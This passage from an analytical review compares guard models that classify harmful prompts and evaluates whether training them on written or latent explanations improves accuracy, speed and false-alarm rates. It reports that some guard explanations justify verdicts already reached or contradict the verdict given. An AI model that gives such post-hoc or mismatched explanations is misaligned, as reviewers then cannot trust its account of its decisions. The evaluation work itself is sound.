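The second stage concentrates on hard examples. The model answers each training example several times. If some answers are right and others wrong, Liu and colleagues use direct preference optimization (DPO) to train it to prefer a right one to a wrong one. Examples with more wrong answers get more weight. This training rewards explanations that end in the correct verdict, whether or not they describe how the model reached it.

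The table shows average F1 on the three tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Training | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 74.7 | 72.7 | 67.5 |
| Labels and explanations | 81.0 | 81.9 | 83.3 |
| The same, plus hard examples | 82.0 | 82.6 | 84.0 |

Explanations seem to help enormously, but the first row is suspicious because the larger models did worse. At detecting refusals, the 8B model trained on the labels of all four datasets scored 56.6, while one trained on WildGuard's labels alone scored 87.7. Something other than the missing explanations probably went wrong, perhaps because the original datasets don't all label refusals. (The 1B figure also disagrees with its own three task scores, which average 72.3.)

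Liu and colleagues also used the explanations to look for faulty labels. Three annotators read the 8B model's explanations as they reviewed cases where it disagreed with the dataset's labels. With the corrected labels, its F1 on harmful prompts rose from 81.1 to 89.9, while Llama Guard 3 gained only 0.9 points. This comparison favours GuardReasoner, because the annotators reviewed only its apparent errors, and a persuasive explanation can convince a reviewer to change a correct label.

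### Three ways to skip the writing

Writing an explanation for every prompt is slow, so three guard models from 2026 train on explanations but do not write them out in full for each decision.

In *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, Sai, Wen and Chen (2026) trained CoLaGuard on GuardReasoner's data. They first taught the model to write the explanations, then replaced the first step of each explanation with a latent step, in which the model receives its own previous internal state as input instead of a word. They replaced one more step at each stage, up to six, and finally removed any remaining text. The finished model takes six latent steps and then gives its verdict.

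A language model normally takes word embeddings as input, and its internal states differ from these. CoLaGuard therefore feeds the model a mixture, 0.6h + 0.4e, where h is the previous state and e is a weighted average of the embeddings of likely next words. Using h alone lowered F1 from 83.8 to 81.8.

Islam and colleagues' LR-Guard adds 32 special tokens after the prompt: 8 for the case that the prompt is safe, 8 for the case that it is unsafe, and 16 for weighing the two. The model processes them all in one pass. Training makes their internal states resemble those of ARBITER, a model from *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) that writes out both cases and the weighing. A separate module can turn the states into text if someone asks for an explanation. LR-Guard also learns from the LEG phrase annotations to name the unsafe phrases in a prompt.

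*DT-Guard* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) has the simplest design. Some of its training examples include an explanation written by the language model GLM-5.1, and others don't. The finished model writes only labels for the user's intent, the type of risk and the safety verdict. Later training stages concentrate on examples that the model got wrong in at least one of three attempts.

### Scores on unfamiliar data

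LR-Guard has the clearest OOD results, because Islam and colleagues trained each version on one dataset and tested it on two others as well. Each cell shows F1 for detecting unsafe prompts, then F1 for naming the unsafe phrases:

| Training data | Tested on AEGIS2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 88.0 / 77.7 | 82.9 / 72.9 | 70.4 / 68.6 |
| WildGuardMix | 82.3 / 77.8 | 88.9 / 78.2 | 69.3 / 68.3 |
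| ToxicChat | 79.4 / 63.7 | 73.8 / 62.2 | 83.7 / 65.7 |

Across the six out-of-distribution tests, LR-Guard averages 76.3 for verdicts, about the same as ARBITER's 76.4. The larger version of LEG, which learned from labels and phrases without written explanations, averages 73.0. LR-Guard leads LEG by more at naming phrases, 68.9 to 59.9. But LEG is a much smaller model, so the explanations may not be the reason LR-Guard scores higher.

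Models trained on labels and closer to LR-Guard in size do almost as well. A Llama 3.1 guard trained on AEGIS2.0 scored 82.1 on WildGuardMix, 0.8 points below LR-Guard. WildGuard, which was trained on WildGuardMix, scored 81.9 on AEGIS2.0, 0.4 points below LR-Guard. The models differ in other ways, but these results make a large benefit from explanations unlikely.

F1 also doesn't show the false alarm rate, which can be high. In the one run for which Islam and colleagues give error rates, the version trained on WildGuardMix wrongly flagged 40% of the harmless prompts in AEGIS2.0, compared with 6% in WildGuardMix's own test set. Some of these errors may reflect disagreement about what counts as harmful. The model flagged only 4% of the innocent prompts with alarming words in XSTest.

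CoLaGuard's results are harder to interpret because five of its ten tests share a source with its training data. On the other five, its F1 scores average 83.2, compared with 82.7 for GuardReasoner 8B. WildGuard, an older model trained without explanations, also averages 83.2.

DT-Guard averages 88.6 on ten sets of prompts and 87.0 on seven sets of responses. Liu and colleagues do not separate familiar sources from unfamiliar ones, so these are not out-of-distribution scores.

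### Ablations without the explanations

An ablation removes one part of a method to find out how much it contributes. DT-Guard is the only one of the three models with an ablation that removes the explanations from training. These models all learned the intent labels, and none wrote explanations when tested:

| Training examples with explanations | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6 |
| All | 82.8 |
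| Half, chosen at random | 84.0 |
| All borderline examples and half of the rest | 86.0 |

Training on explanations for every example made the model worse. Its developers attribute this to the model learning to give a verdict after writing an explanation, then having to give one without writing. The best mixture of examples with and without explanations scored only 0.4 points higher than training without explanations, and the paper doesn't report variation between runs. Later stages raised the score to 87.8, but no model trained without explanations went through the same stages. Most of that gain came from DPO, which might have worked just as well on labels alone.

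Sai and colleagues tested the finished CoLaGuard with fewer latent steps. F1 fell from 83.8 with six steps to 82.4 with four, 82.3 with two and 80.9 with none. The model evidently uses its latent steps, but a model trained to take six might do badly without them even if the explanations had taught it nothing. Training a version on labels alone would have shown whether the explanations helped.

LR-Guard has no such version either. Islam and colleagues instead replaced the internal states of its special tokens with states from another prompt. LR-Guard's confidence in the correct label rose on average when both prompts had the same correct label, and generally fell when the labels differed. The tokens therefore influence the verdict, but they need not contain any reasoning, because tokens that recorded only "safe" or "unsafe" would give the same result.

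### Removing only the reasoning

Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, ran the comparison that was missing, using GuardReasoner's data. Na trained each model on the same 127,465 examples, once with the explanation before the verdict and once with the verdict alone. The base model, the training schedule and everything else stayed the same. The table shows average F1 over three runs:

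| Model | Parameters | With explanations | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5 | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT (LeanGuard) | 395 million | – | 82.90 |

The first row is the best evidence, and it shows no benefit from explanations. Na treats the T5 result more cautiously, because T5 may have trouble continuing from its own mistakes in long texts. LeanGuard is an encoder, which doesn't write text, so it has no version with explanations. Its lead shows that a small model trained on labels can be good enough, but some of that lead may come from ModernBERT's newer pretraining.

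Na's results also help explain GuardReasoner's. The 1B models trained with explanations scored almost the same in the two studies, 81.35 and 81.0. With labels only, Na's model scored 81.42 and Liu and colleagues' scored 74.7. The results therefore differ almost entirely in how well a model can do without explanations. Na's label-only score is more credible, because the label-only models in the GuardReasoner study got worse as they got larger. Even the released GuardReasoner 1B, which also had the second training stage, scored only 82.05 on Na's tests.

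This also weakens the case for CoLaGuard, because matching GuardReasoner's accuracy doesn't show that explanations helped if a model trained only on labels can match it too.

Larger models might still benefit from explanations. Na's conclusion covers models with 3 billion parameters, but the only evidence at that size is that the released GuardReasoner 3B did no better than LeanGuard. Liu and colleagues trained the same 3B model with explanations and with labels alone, and it scored 9.2 points higher with explanations, but their label-only scores are in doubt.

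### When the verdict is settled

Na also argues that the explanation merely justifies a verdict the model has already reached. When Na had the reasoning guard write its explanation several times for each input and took the majority verdict, the verdict changed on only 5.08% of inputs. Na also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognize the verdict from the model's internal state at the end of the explanation. The probe gave the harmful class about the same probability, 0.67, near the beginning of the explanation as at the end.

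The first measurement is weak evidence, because a model that reasoned soundly would also reach the same verdict each time. The second is better, but a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, and a flat average can hide changes on individual prompts. A more direct test would replace the explanation with one that argues for the opposite verdict and check whether the verdict changes.

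LR-Guard's reconstructed explanations come after the verdict and cannot affect it. An annotator checked 100 of them and found that 15 supported a different verdict from the one LR-Guard gave. Anyone using these explanations to review decisions would sometimes read a justification for a verdict that LR-Guard did not give.

Other guard models' explanations often don't quote the relevant evidence. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these explanations with passages that three large language models had marked as evidence. YuFeng-XGuard-8B, the best of the three guards that write explanations, had an F1 of 88.3 for its verdicts on prompts but only 11.7 for word overlap with the marked evidence. Much of the gap may come from paraphrasing, since a good explanation needn't repeat the prompt's words. The overlap score also measures how plausible an explanation is, not whether it reflects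 how the guard reached its verdict.

### Results at a strict false positive rate

Most prompts sent to a chatbot are harmless, so even a false positive rate of 1% produces many false alarms, 10,000 for every million harmless prompts. Na therefore set each guard's cut-off so that it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs, then measured what share of harmful ones it caught. LeanGuard caught 44.8% and the reasoning guard 10.1%.

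Na attributes the difference to the reasoning guard's scores, which are mostly close to 0 or 1. Suppose a guard gives nearly identical high scores to 60% of harmful prompts and 3% of harmless ones. No cut-off can then separate most of those harmful prompts from those harmless ones, so keeping false alarms to 1% means missing most harmful prompts.

But the two guards also differ in model type, since LeanGuard is an encoder and the reasoning guard is a language model, and Na computed their scores differently. The right comparison is with the Llama model trained on labels alone, but Na does not report its result. Writing an explanation may well push scores towards 0 or 1, but this experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of the model type.

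### Computing cost at use

The published times per query, in milliseconds, vary enormously:

| Comparison | With written explanation | With latent reasoning | Verdict only, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner 8B and its label-only version | 36 | – | 14 |
| GuardReasoner 8B, CoLaGuard 8B and Llama Guard 3 | 4,408 | 342 | 111 |
| ARBITER and LR-Guard, one prompt at a time | 9,821 | 505 | – |
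| ARBITER and LR-Guard, 50 prompts at a time | 664 | 61 | – |

Only times within a row are comparable. GuardReasoner 8B's times in the first two rows differ by a factor of more than 100, although both studies used one H100 chip. The shorter time probably comes from processing many queries together. Latent reasoning is about 11 to 19 times faster than writing the explanation, but in the second row it still takes three times as long as giving a verdict directly. LR-Guard's times include naming the unsafe phrases. Its preliminary verdict alone takes 70 milliseconds for a single prompt, and reconstructing the full explanation brings the total to 2,800 milliseconds.

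Na estimates that LeanGuard needs about 100 times less computation than a 1B reasoning guard. The estimate multiplies the number of tokens generated by the ratio of the models' sizes, which assumes that the guard reprocesses the whole prompt for each new token. Ordinary software stores the earlier results instead. For a 500-token prompt and a 250-token explanation, the reasoning guard processes 750 tokens with about three times as many parameters as LeanGuard, so it does roughly five times the arithmetic. The delay is a bigger problem than the arithmetic, because the guard has to generate the 250 tokens one after another before it gives a verdict.

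### Did the two sides test the same thing?

The studies mostly tested different questions. Na tested whether writing an explanation before the verdict makes a guard more accurate. The CoLaGuard and LR-Guard studies tested whether a guard that has learned from explanations can stop writing them without losing accuracy. Their findings can both be right, because unwritten (latent) reasoning can match the accuracy of written reasoning even if written reasoning didn't improve accuracy.

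DT-Guard's ablation comes closest to testing whether training on explanations helps a guard model that doesn't write them after training. Explanations improved performance by at most 0.4 points, and performance fell by 2.8 points when every example had one.

None of these studies isolates the effect of explanations on unfamiliar data. Na's averages cover 13 tests, six of which share a source with the training data, so a loss on familiar sources could offset a gain on new ones. Developers could use LR-Guard's training setup to isolate the effect by training three versions on one dataset, all with the same 32 tokens: one with real explanations, one with explanations shuffled between prompts, and one with none. They could then compare the three on the other two datasets.
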